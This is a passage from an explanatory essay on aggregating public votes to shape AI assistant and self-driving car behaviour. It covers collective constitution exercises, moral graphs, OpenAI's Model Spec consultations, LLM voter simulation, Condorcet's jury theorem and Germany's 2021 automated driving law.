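The existing forums provide little evidence for this proposal. Participants in the 2023 and 2024 forums deliberated separately in each country, so the forums didn't test whether people from rival countries could reach a shared judgment or whether governments would trust the result. The stag hunt comparison holds only if each side prefers a shared slowdown to winning, and an assembly could not create that preference in a government that lacked it. Organisers would need to recruit people by lot even in countries whose governments object, then protect them from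 pressure at home.

Other campaigners also want to start locally. The Citizens' Track on AI, whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants international negotiations on AI to include both community assemblies and global deliberation. In September 2026, it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the community assemblies. Frazier (2026) explains the appeal of such ideas when introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*: the public increasingly wants AI regulation, but polls show only broadly what kind.

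## How have public votes been used to set the behaviour of AI assistants?

A car whose brakes have failed can do only two or three things, so the organisers of a vote can show people all of them. Organisers can't do this for an AI assistant, a product that uses a language model to answer requests and carry out tasks. It could answer a question about abortion in countless ways, and users will soon ask it something no organiser thought of. Some organisers therefore ask people to vote on written principles, such as "AI should be respectful", which apply to every request but don't specify what a respectful answer would be. Others show people one request with several sample answers and ask which is best. The result is much clearer, but someone has to work out what it implies for other requests.

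Companies were already using votes to train assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers compare sample answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI* that many versions of this method use the Bradley–Terry model, which Freedman and colleagues used to score kidney patients. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe the voters as a small set of contractors who take instructions from an even smaller set of employees. In public exercises, more people vote, often on something other than sample answers.

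### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to write principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles, or constitution. A language model compares possible answers to a request and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." The developer then trains the assistant on these choices. The people who write the list therefore influence a very large number of comparisons.

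Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company and matched them to the US population on age, gender, income and region, but not on race, which the company did not track. They also turned away people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The researchers thought the filter would not bias the sample much, because a Pew survey from March 2023 had found that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But the same figure suggests the filter could have excluded as many as four in ten adults, and people who have never discussed AI may still have to deal with it at work or at the doctor's.

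Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. The researchers supplied 21 example statements because participants in pilots without examples had often been confused. Seven of the examples were based on Anthropic's own constitution. In all, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

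The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a chatbot could not do so. This made sense in 2023, but an assistant that can send emails could report a crime, and the public may well have views on whether it should.

To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues wanted statements that people with different outlooks accepted. Software placed each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and looked for clusters. It found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement then received a score called *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated levels of agreement in the two groups:

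score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Suppose group A contains 65% of participants and group B the other 35%. If 85% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. If 98% of group A and 60% of group B agree with another statement, its overall support is still about 85%, but it scores only 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59. Under this rule, a statement loses points for being unpopular with one group, whatever that group's size.

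This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a separate group. If 5% of participants agreed with each other, they would probably still be placed in one of the two large clusters, where their votes would barely affect the score. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description oversimplifies how the process treats the two clusters, but it is about right for anyone whose views neither cluster represents.

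The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The length of that constitution therefore determined how much support a public principle needed, and the lowest accepted score was 0.723. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model. They gave every principle equal importance, although participants probably cared more about some than others, and left the model to handle conflicts between principles.

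Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard constitution, using the same data and settings, so any systematic difference should come from the principles. The last two rows of the table use Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into points. Human raters chatted with two models at once and chose the better response at each turn.

| | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
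|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant, and only just. A gap of 22 Elo points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters found the standard model very slightly less harmful. (The paper's own table labels this score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but its text treats it as harmlessness.)

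The two models differed most clearly in social bias. The test poses questions without giving enough information to answer them. For example, it might describe a young man and an old man at a bus stop and ask which of them is forgetful. A model that names the old man is relying on a stereotype. The public model showed less bias than the standard one in all nine categories tested, and the gap was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution mentions and the standard one does not.

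Another test compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with the answers of Americans ranging from very conservative to very liberal. The public model resembled every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less than the standard model did, even though it was trained on the wishes of a representative sample. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give a political opinion, since participants had asked for an impartial assistant. If so, the result is not a failure, because people can want an assistant that does not share their opinions.

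None of these tests measures whether the public model follows the public's principles. Huang and colleagues admit this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Huang and colleagues did find some responses that fit the public's principles. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the standard model refused to answer. But they had designed such prompts to bring out differences between the models.

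Participants agreed with each other more than one might expect. For a typical statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". Klingefjord and colleagues offer another explanation, that the statements are vague, and cite "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun" as examples. Two people can both vote for the first statement and still disagree about every case in which it matters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest showing future participants examples of how a model would behave.

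### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find out what lies behind such phrases, with support from a programme on democratic input run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They recruited 500 Americans who matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three requests to an assistant: one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, one from a parent who asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and one asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

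A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what the assistant should consider. If someone answered with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of such points of attention that matter to the person in their own right. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second check reflects a value, because the person cares about closeness for its own sake.

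The chatbot summarised each value on a card, which the participant could edit. For the abortion request, one participant might want the assistant to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another might want it to help her find people in her life with more experience. These values are easier to reconcile than "pro-choice" and "pro-life", since a single answer could satisfy both. But they concern how the assistant should help the girl. Someone who thinks abortion is murder has a view about what she may do, and a card about finding wise advisers leaves that view out.

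GPT-4 then wrote short stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and participants voted on whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, each labelled with the kind of situation it applies to. It contained only one small cycle of the sort that Condorcet described, and the researchers ignored the arrows in it.

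Klingefjord and colleagues chose the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than three other values, and value D wiser than A. If only direct wins count, A beats D by 3 to 1. In a simplified version of PageRank, every value starts with one point and passes all its points to the value judged wiser than it. A receives three points, adds its own and passes four to D, which wins with five. This makes sense if people who judge D wiser than A, and A wiser than the other three, would also judge D wiser than those three. The researchers report that this seems to hold over one step and say that it needs more research.

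They argue that the method lets values informed by relevant experience rank highest without anyone appointing experts. Their evidence is a value called "Informed Autonomy", which women who had considered an abortion expressed most often. As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence covers one value in one scenario, and treating these women as the experts is contested. An opponent of abortion might give more weight to people who had regretted one.

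About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% considered their value's position in the graph fair. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises like Anthropic's, and their own process scored higher than both on every question they compared.

The stories are a more serious problem. Klingefjord and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been judging how persuasive the stories were. A simple check would be to show other participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction. If those participants also thought the person had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the writing rather than the values. The researchers admit that a convincing story could sway people and that they do not know by how much.

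They also reject averaging values or choosing them by majority vote, because people's values improve with experience and an average would capture "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". Yet each arrow in the graph depends on a majority vote about what counts as an improvement. They build the graph but leave training a model on it for later.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

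OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI had already revised it partly in response to outside feedback, according to the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). In August 2025, it reported a more systematic exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English.

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants saw between five and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers. Three answers represented different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. Participants, who did not read the Spec, ranked the answers and explained their ranking in their own words.

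OpenAI compared these rankings with its own rules by having another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI concedes, its ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences. The model may agree with people partly because it has learned what they like, whatever the Spec contains. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec, or with the Spec's rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be weak evidence about the Spec.

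OpenAI then used two methods to look for changes that would close the gaps. In the automated method, a model analysed the disagreements, proposed new wording, and checked whether rankings based on that wording came closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation.

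Internal reviewers at OpenAI decided what to do with the proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to chatbots, lists three decisions:

- OpenAI adopted a clarification that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting.
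- It deferred a change to allow erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product development.

The refusal is defensible. A participant who ranks four answers to one request has no reason to think about someone sending a million personalised messages. OpenAI also notes that people judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. But OpenAI designed the exercise that left these things out, and it did not take its final proposals back to the participants. An organiser can always find something voters did not consider, so this reason for overruling them would be more convincing if OpenAI had first shown them the omitted issues and asked again.

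### Who set the agenda and who decided

| Exercise | What people judged | Who chose the questions | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Short written principles | Participants, after the researchers' examples and subject to their moderation | The researchers, who set the cut-off and edited the wording |
| Moral graph elicitation | Whether a change of values made someone wiser | The researchers chose the requests, and GPT-4 wrote the stories | The researchers' formula, though no model used the result |
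| Collective alignment | Four answers to each request | OpenAI | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

The public had the most control over the agenda in Anthropic's exercise, which produced an experimental model, and the least in OpenAI's, which changed the rules for a product already in use. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would not be surprising, because a company risks less by letting participants propose anything if it has not promised to sell the result.

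### What the companies do now

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. That is a small part of what participants had proposed. Frazier (2026) writes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or the equivalent documents at other leading companies.

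OpenAI still treats the public as an adviser. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and exercises such as collective alignment, in which the company says it is still investing.

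The Spec also separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI said in 2025 that public input was less likely to change rules of higher authority, so voters have most influence over settings that users can often change for themselves. That influence still has some value, because many people never change a default. But a collective decision matters most for the rules that users can't override, and OpenAI is least willing to follow one on those rules.

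In January 2026 OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed analysis of what its participants wanted. *CoVal* collected criteria for a good answer to each of 986 requests. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. Participants wanted the assistant to warn him about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype, and they gave a negative rating to helping him avoid hiring women by legal means.

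These criteria show why people prefer an answer, which a ranking alone does not. Hitzig and colleagues published the criteria in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while the shorter one keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per request. They warn that the shorter version often reflects participants' dominant views, and that both versions represent the views of the participants, not OpenAI.

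The full version scores an answer by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then adding up the results for the criteria that the answer meets. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12, while one that a single participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10. Nobody else saw the criteria that participants wrote themselves, so a few people with strong feelings can affect the score considerably.

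In a follow-up study with 982 people and 140 of the requests, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. This is expected, because averaging removes individual differences that no single score could match. A company that wants one default for everyone may care mostly about the group figure, but the individual figure shows how many people that default would fail to please.

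Governments and civic groups have also been consulting the public. Rose lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California among the current American efforts. They aim to inform public policy on AI more broadly, rather than to persuade a company to edit its own document.

### A council to choose constitutions

In June 2026, Frazier proposed that a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans choose three constitutions, and that the US government buy only models that adhere to one of them. A company could ignore the council, but it would lose its federal contracts. Frazier expects other large customers to prefer the approved models too.

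Members would serve for two years, after three months of training. They would select from constitutions submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would help to vet the training material, check the submitted constitutions for gaps and risks, and test how models trained on each one perform. It could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

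The tests improve on asking people to judge principles from their wording. Council members could compare how two models respond when someone asks for help with a risky medical decision, and three months is far longer than the 15 minutes a typical participant spent on the moral graph.

However, most people could get a constitution onto the list only by running a large petition, while a company could submit one directly. If the candidates are mostly company documents, the council will choose among rules that companies already like. Each company could then adopt whichever of the three suits it best. The government body would also have considerable influence through the training and the risk analysis, and it answers to the same government that buys the models.

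Frazier does not specify how the 100 members would vote, and the voting rule could decide the outcome. Suppose 60 members favour constitutions A, B and C, and the other 40 favour only D. If each member can vote for up to three and the three with the most votes win, A, B and C get 60 votes each and D gets 40, so the minority supports none of the winners. A proportional rule would give one of the three places to D. Choosing several winners can accommodate people who disagree, but only if the council uses a rule designed for that.

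### Can a language model stand in for the voters?

All these exercises take time and money, and a model could generate answers to the same questions in minutes. OpenAI's automated procedure already used a model to predict whether a change would bring its rules closer to participants' preferences. A developer might go further and use a model's answers instead of participants' answers.

The Moral Machine is convenient for comparing AI models' moral preferences with people's because so many people have answered its questions. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto gave its dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all since replaced by newer models. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in some respects. The models' preferences also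 tended to be more extreme than people's.

That last finding matters for voting because a model can agree with the majority and still leave out the minority. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared the younger group about 74% of the time, but a thousand copies of a model that always spares the younger group would vote 1,000 to 0. Even an aggregation rule that protects minorities could not correct this, because the dissenting quarter of the votes would already be missing.

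Ahmad and Takemoto repeated the test on 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025). Commercial models, and open ones with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), came relatively close to human judgments. Newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models put too much weight on particular principles. A developer therefore can't assume that a newer version will be a better substitute for voters, and would have to compare each version's judgments with those of real people.

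In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin and colleagues translated dilemmas of this kind into more than 100 languages and tested 19 models. The models' agreement with human preferences varied significantly between languages. Some of this variation may come from the comparison itself, since the human data are sorted by country and many languages are spoken in several countries. But a model that represents English speakers fairly well could still misrepresent people who speak another language, and the developer might not notice.

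Even a close match would be weak evidence that a model can predict votes on a new question. The Moral Machine's results have been public since 2018, so a model may have learned from articles about them that people prefer to save the young. Kidney allocation is a less famous test, and the priorities of the models in *Who Gets the Kidney?* differed sharply from people's. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could, unlike McElfresh and colleagues' human voters.

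Researchers use simulated respondents to try to restore the missing variety. They describe a particular person to the model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this for a whole sample. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions based on real participants in American surveys, and its answers reproduced many of the differences between political and demographic groups.

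Richer descriptions can produce good predictions about individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model matched each person's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the person did when retaking it two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would get 68% right. However, the researchers first had to recruit and interview a thousand people, whom they could have asked to vote instead.

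Cheaper simulations have worked less well. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT take on the identities of many Americans and rate how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the simulated people varied less than real ones, and the relationships between their characteristics and their opinions were often wrong. Small changes in wording altered the results, as did repeating the same question three months later. The simulated South Korean citizens in the 2026 study of deliberation did even worse.

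Simulated respondents are least reliable on what the organiser of a vote needs to know, which is how many people object, who they are and how strongly they feel. A simulation that gets the average right can predict which of two answers most people prefer, but OpenAI's participants already agreed with the company on most of those choices. Simulations seem better suited to preparing a vote, for instance by finding confusing questions before real people see them.

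## Does a majority's preference make an outcome right?

Even a perfect count of votes would only show what people prefer. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in the 18th century that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Scenario voting is open to the same complaint, because the fact that most people would have a self-driving car spare a child does not imply that the car ought to do so.

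*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) objects that the Moral Machine's data are descriptive rather than normative, meaning that they record what people prefer and not what is right. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that Noothigattu and colleagues don't explain the step from one to the other in their proposal to automate decisions by combining people's opinions. Edmond Awad, who helped write that proposal, has said that the Moral Machine's original purpose was purely to describe preferences.

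The objection shows that the argument lacks a premise, and a defender of voting could supply one of three:

- The majority's preference is evidence of what is right.
- The vote makes a decision legitimate, whether or not it is right.
- The vote predicts what people will accept, and acceptance matters.

### Votes as evidence

Condorcet's 1785 book, the source of the voting cycles described earlier, also contains an argument for trusting majorities, now called the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and three voters each have a 60% chance of choosing correctly, independently of one another. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one voter.

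For any odd number of voters n, the calculation adds up the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The table shows how quickly the result changes with the size of the group.

| Chance that each voter is right | 3 voters | 101 voters | 10,001 voters |
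|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 51% | 51% | 58% | 98% |
| 60% | 65% | 98% | almost 100% |

Majority voting in a large group turns a slight individual tendency to be right or wrong into near certainty. If voters are right a little less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

So a defender of voting has to show that voters do better than chance, and can't do this from the votes alone. In a large electorate of the kind Condorcet described, the share of votes for the correct answer is close to p, each voter's chance of being right. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared the younger group about 74% of the time. If the theorem applied to them, p would be about 74% or about 26%, depending on whether sparing the younger group was correct, and the vote totals would be the same either way. Weather forecasters can be tested against their past forecasts,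 but nobody has a list of moral verdicts marked right and wrong to test voters against.

A majority can also be wrong because voters make the same mistake. Suppose voters are right 70% of the time in three quarters of all scenarios, but a misleading detail in the remaining quarter cuts this to 30%. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6). But the majority in a group of 101 is right in only about 75% of scenarios, and a million voters would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong when the detail misleads people.

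Moral prejudice, like a misleading detail, often leads many people to the same wrong judgment. Savulescu and colleagues point out that beliefs in the inferiority of women and the superiority of white people were until recently widespread, and in some cases almost universal. They also cite the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that most intuitive moral judgments probably come from discarded religions, warped views of sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. Singer would disregard such judgments altogether.

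Savulescu and colleagues think an intuition can justify a moral view unless someone shows that the intuition is a bias, and that an intuition gains support if people in many cultures share it. The second claim is plausible when the cultures formed their views separately. But all nine of the Moral Machine's preferences were widely shared, including the preference for executives over homeless people, so agreement between countries can't show whether a shared preference is an insight or a prejudice.

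The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Moral realists believe that moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny this, and if they are right, there is no independent truth for the votes to be evidence of. A third view is that "right" means whatever a society endorses on reflection, in which case a good enough vote would measure rightness directly. An unwelcome consequence of this view is that the first people to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it would have been mistaken until they had persuaded enough of their neighbours.

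### What dilemmas are for

LaCroix argues that researchers who look for the right answer to a trolley problem misunderstand why philosophers invented it. Foot was writing about abortion, and she used trams because few readers have firm opinions about them, so they could consider the underlying principle without first taking sides.

Philosophers compare cases to find principles that explain people's moral judgments. Diverting the trolley and pushing the man off the footbridge result in the same number of deaths, yet most people judge them differently. Foot proposed that a duty not to harm people usually outweighs a duty to help them. On LaCroix's account, this conclusion is conditional. If you have these intuitions, the principle explains them, but the dilemma cannot show that someone with different intuitions is mistaken.

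In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test cases and a way of scoring a system's answers. An image classifier that correctly labels 85% of a standard set of pictures scores 85%, and people agree on what the pictures show. If a car's software matched the Moral Machine majority in 85% of dilemmas, the score would measure its agreement with visitors to a website. LaCroix objects that researchers then describe the score as a measure of ethical behaviour, which treats survey data as a stand-in for moral facts.

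Kim and colleagues, one of LaCroix's examples, do not fit his charge. They tested their model on Moral Machine data by predicting how particular people would answer their remaining questions, and those people's answers are the right test of such predictions. It would be a mistake to cite the model's accuracy as proof that a car behaves well. LaCroix expects companies to be tempted to make that kind of claim. If researchers accept a set of dilemmas as the standard test, a manufacturer could advertise its car as ethical because the car's choices resemble the average respondent's.

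LaCroix also claims that dilemmas have no right answers "by design". He partly takes this back in a footnote, where he accepts that dilemmas could be used to check machines if philosophers had established that one theory, such as utilitarianism, was correct. In that case the dilemmas would have had right answers all along. He doesn't need so strong a claim to rule out the benchmark. It is enough to show, as he does, that there is no agreed set of answers to mark a machine against.

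He concedes to anti-realists that if there are no moral facts, data like the Moral Machine's are the right tool for measuring what society finds acceptable, as long as researchers say that this is what they are measuring. A designer could accept that description and still want to follow the vote, but would then need some other reason, most obviously legitimacy, to do what most people find acceptable.

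### Legitimacy without correctness

People can have good reason to obey a law they think is mistaken, because of how their representatives made it. A defender of voting can argue that people similarly have good reason to accept a self-driving car's rules, even if the voters weren't wise, provided that those subject to the rules had a fair say in them.

A web poll is a poor basis for binding everyone to the majority's preference. Its visitors were answering questions for a research project, not adopting a rule for the roads, and pedestrians who had never heard of the site agreed to nothing. Elections also lack the consent of everyone they bind, but the losers had the same opportunity to vote as the winners, and they can try to reverse the result at the next election.

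The sample is a problem for equality as well as accuracy. Re-weighting the answers may improve an estimate of what the public wants, but it doesn't give a say to people who didn't take part. A random sample comes closer to treating people as equals because everyone has the same chance of selection, even though few are chosen.

Rights limit what even a fair vote can authorise. Savulescu and colleagues say that policymakers should ignore a preference for saving one's own ethnic group, however strong it is. No vote, even a referendum with full turnout, would make a rule based on that preference acceptable, and a more protective way of counting votes would be only an indirect defence against it. The philosopher John Harris, whom they quote, goes further and calls the idea that individual preference might decide who is spared "outrageous in the extreme". He considers the Moral Machine research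 useless.

The principle of equality gives less guidance about age. Savulescu and colleagues note that moral theories treat people as having equal standing but interpret this differently. Utilitarians count each person's happiness equally, which can favour someone with more years left to enjoy. Followers of Immanuel Kant take equality to mean that each person has a dignity that rules out such comparisons. An egalitarian might want everyone to face the same risk. So one voter could favour the child and another insist on a coin toss, and both could sincerely claim to be treating people as equals.

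On their view, a policy is legitimate in a democracy only if the public has some role in shaping it, but electing the lawmakers can be enough. Public support for a particular policy is then one reason in its favour, which other reasons can outweigh. This seems right, and it implies that an online poll has some value as information but lacks the authority of a law.

### The German rules

Germany has had to choose between popular preferences and a principle of equal treatment. In June 2017 its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules. Rules 7, 8 and 9 deal with unavoidable crashes, and the table compares these three rules with the preferences of Moral Machine visitors.

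| Trade-off | Moral Machine visitors | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Strongly favoured humans | Human life has priority |
| Younger or older | Strongly favoured the young | No distinction allowed |
| Female or male, fit or large | Favoured women and the fit, less strongly | No distinction allowed |
| More or fewer people | Strongly favoured saving more | No offsetting of victims, but programming that generally reduces injuries "may be justifiable" |
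| Pedestrians or passengers | Slightly favoured pedestrians | People who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people |

The disagreement is largest over age, though its size depends on how researchers ask the question. Bigman and Gray found that most people wanted cars to ignore age when equal treatment was an option. The commission's position may therefore be closer to what the public wants from a law than the website's results suggest.

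The commission also doubted that anyone should write such choices into software at all. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide, after considering the circumstances, that the driver is not to blame. The commission thought that such a judgment, made afterwards about a particular driver and emergency, could not easily be turned into a general rule written in advance. This is a serious reason for caution, although a car without an explicit rule will still hit someone in such an emergency.

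Voting would have been an odd way to set the commission's rules, but the commission was not representative either. The transport minister appointed its 14 members, who included professors, lawyers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation. Only one member was a woman, a smaller share than among the website's visitors. The commission's authority had to come from its members' expertise and from whatever parliament later did with their advice.

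In 2021 parliament turned part of the advice into law. The government's bill, which the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) sets out, covers vehicles that drive themselves within officially approved areas. Each must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- The system aims to avoid and reduce harm.
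- If harm is unavoidable, it takes account of the importance of what is at stake and gives human life the highest priority.
- If every option endangers human life, it gives no further weight to personal features.

A parliamentary committee backed an amended version of the bill with the votes of the conservatives, the Social Democrats and the liberal FDP, according to the Bundestag. The act took effect in July 2021 with its provisions on crashes almost unchanged. A vehicle must therefore comply with the ban on weighing personal features to be approved. A manufacturer that programmed the website's preference for the young into such a car could not lawfully put it on German roads.

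The bill omitted the commission's ban on offsetting victims. It requires the system to reduce harm but does not specify whether a car may swerve into one person to avoid five. German law therefore overrides one of the public's three strongest preferences, adopts another, and leaves the preference for saving more people unsettled.

*World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a Technical University of Munich article featuring the commission member Christoph Lütge, is headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Under the act, the decision about whether age counts was made by elected lawmakers, whom voters can replace, and no longer rests with programmers. That gives the rule a much better claim to legitimacy than a web poll could, though the rule could still be wrong.

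### Ill-informed voters and the need to predict them

In their 2020 article, the first objection Awad and colleagues list to their project is that citizens are "too naïve". According to this objection, lay people may answer from bias or ignorance, and it is irresponsible even to ask them about something as complex as the ethics of driverless cars.

When the question is one of fact, an organiser would do better to inform the voters or ask experts than to rely on a lay majority. Under the jury theorem, a majority of 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time is right more often than a single expert who is right 90% of the time. But a majority of five such experts, voting independently, would be right 99% of the time. Lay people's mistakes on technical matters are also unlikely to be independent, since many people share the same misconceptions about braking distances or organ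 transplants.

Expertise in values is harder to identify. Savulescu and colleagues expect policymakers to be better moral judges than ordinary people, but they cite evidence that a dilemma's framing influences philosophers too. They warn that relying on philosophers' intuitions could replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

Awad and colleagues leave the rules to experts and don't claim that the voters are well informed. They argue that experts need to know what the public values, even when they overrule the public. For example, if German officials know that many people would save a child over an older adult, they can explain in advance why the rules ban choosing by age, instead of having to do so after a crash.

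This is a good reply because it works even if the public is wrong. It doesn't assume that we ought to do what people prefer, and only predicts how they will react. But the evidence for that prediction is weaker than Awad and colleagues suggest. They say that a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers might be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but "stir anger" in the United States, Sweden and Britain. Yet visitors from every country favoured the law-abiding, and even those from the country with the weakest preference spared people crossing legally more than 60% of the time. A somewhat smaller majority for a rule is weak evidence that the rule will make people angry.

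Public acceptance of a rule can also matter morally. Suppose conventional cars kill 100 people a year. Driverless cars that follow rule A would prevent 80% of the deaths among the drivers who switch, and cars that follow rule B would prevent 75%. If 40% of drivers would accept A and 80% would accept B, then A would leave 68 deaths a year and B would leave 40. A regulator who cares about saving lives has a strong reason to choose B, even though A is the safer rule.

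If enough buyers liked a racist program, counting acceptance could favour it, so acceptance can't be the only test. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* points out that if the right action in some crash is to sacrifice the passenger, customers may not want a car that does so, and the manufacturer then profits from calling a different action ethical. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but were reluctant to buy them, which suggests that this conflict between ethics and sales is real.

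Policymakers can try to change buyers' reluctance. Savulescu and colleagues would use incentives or even compulsion to get people into more ethical cars, as governments do with other problems where everyone would rather someone else made the sacrifice. A tax discount on a safer car might work, but compulsion risks keeping people in conventional cars, as Bonnefon and colleagues warned.

### Collective reflective equilibrium in practice

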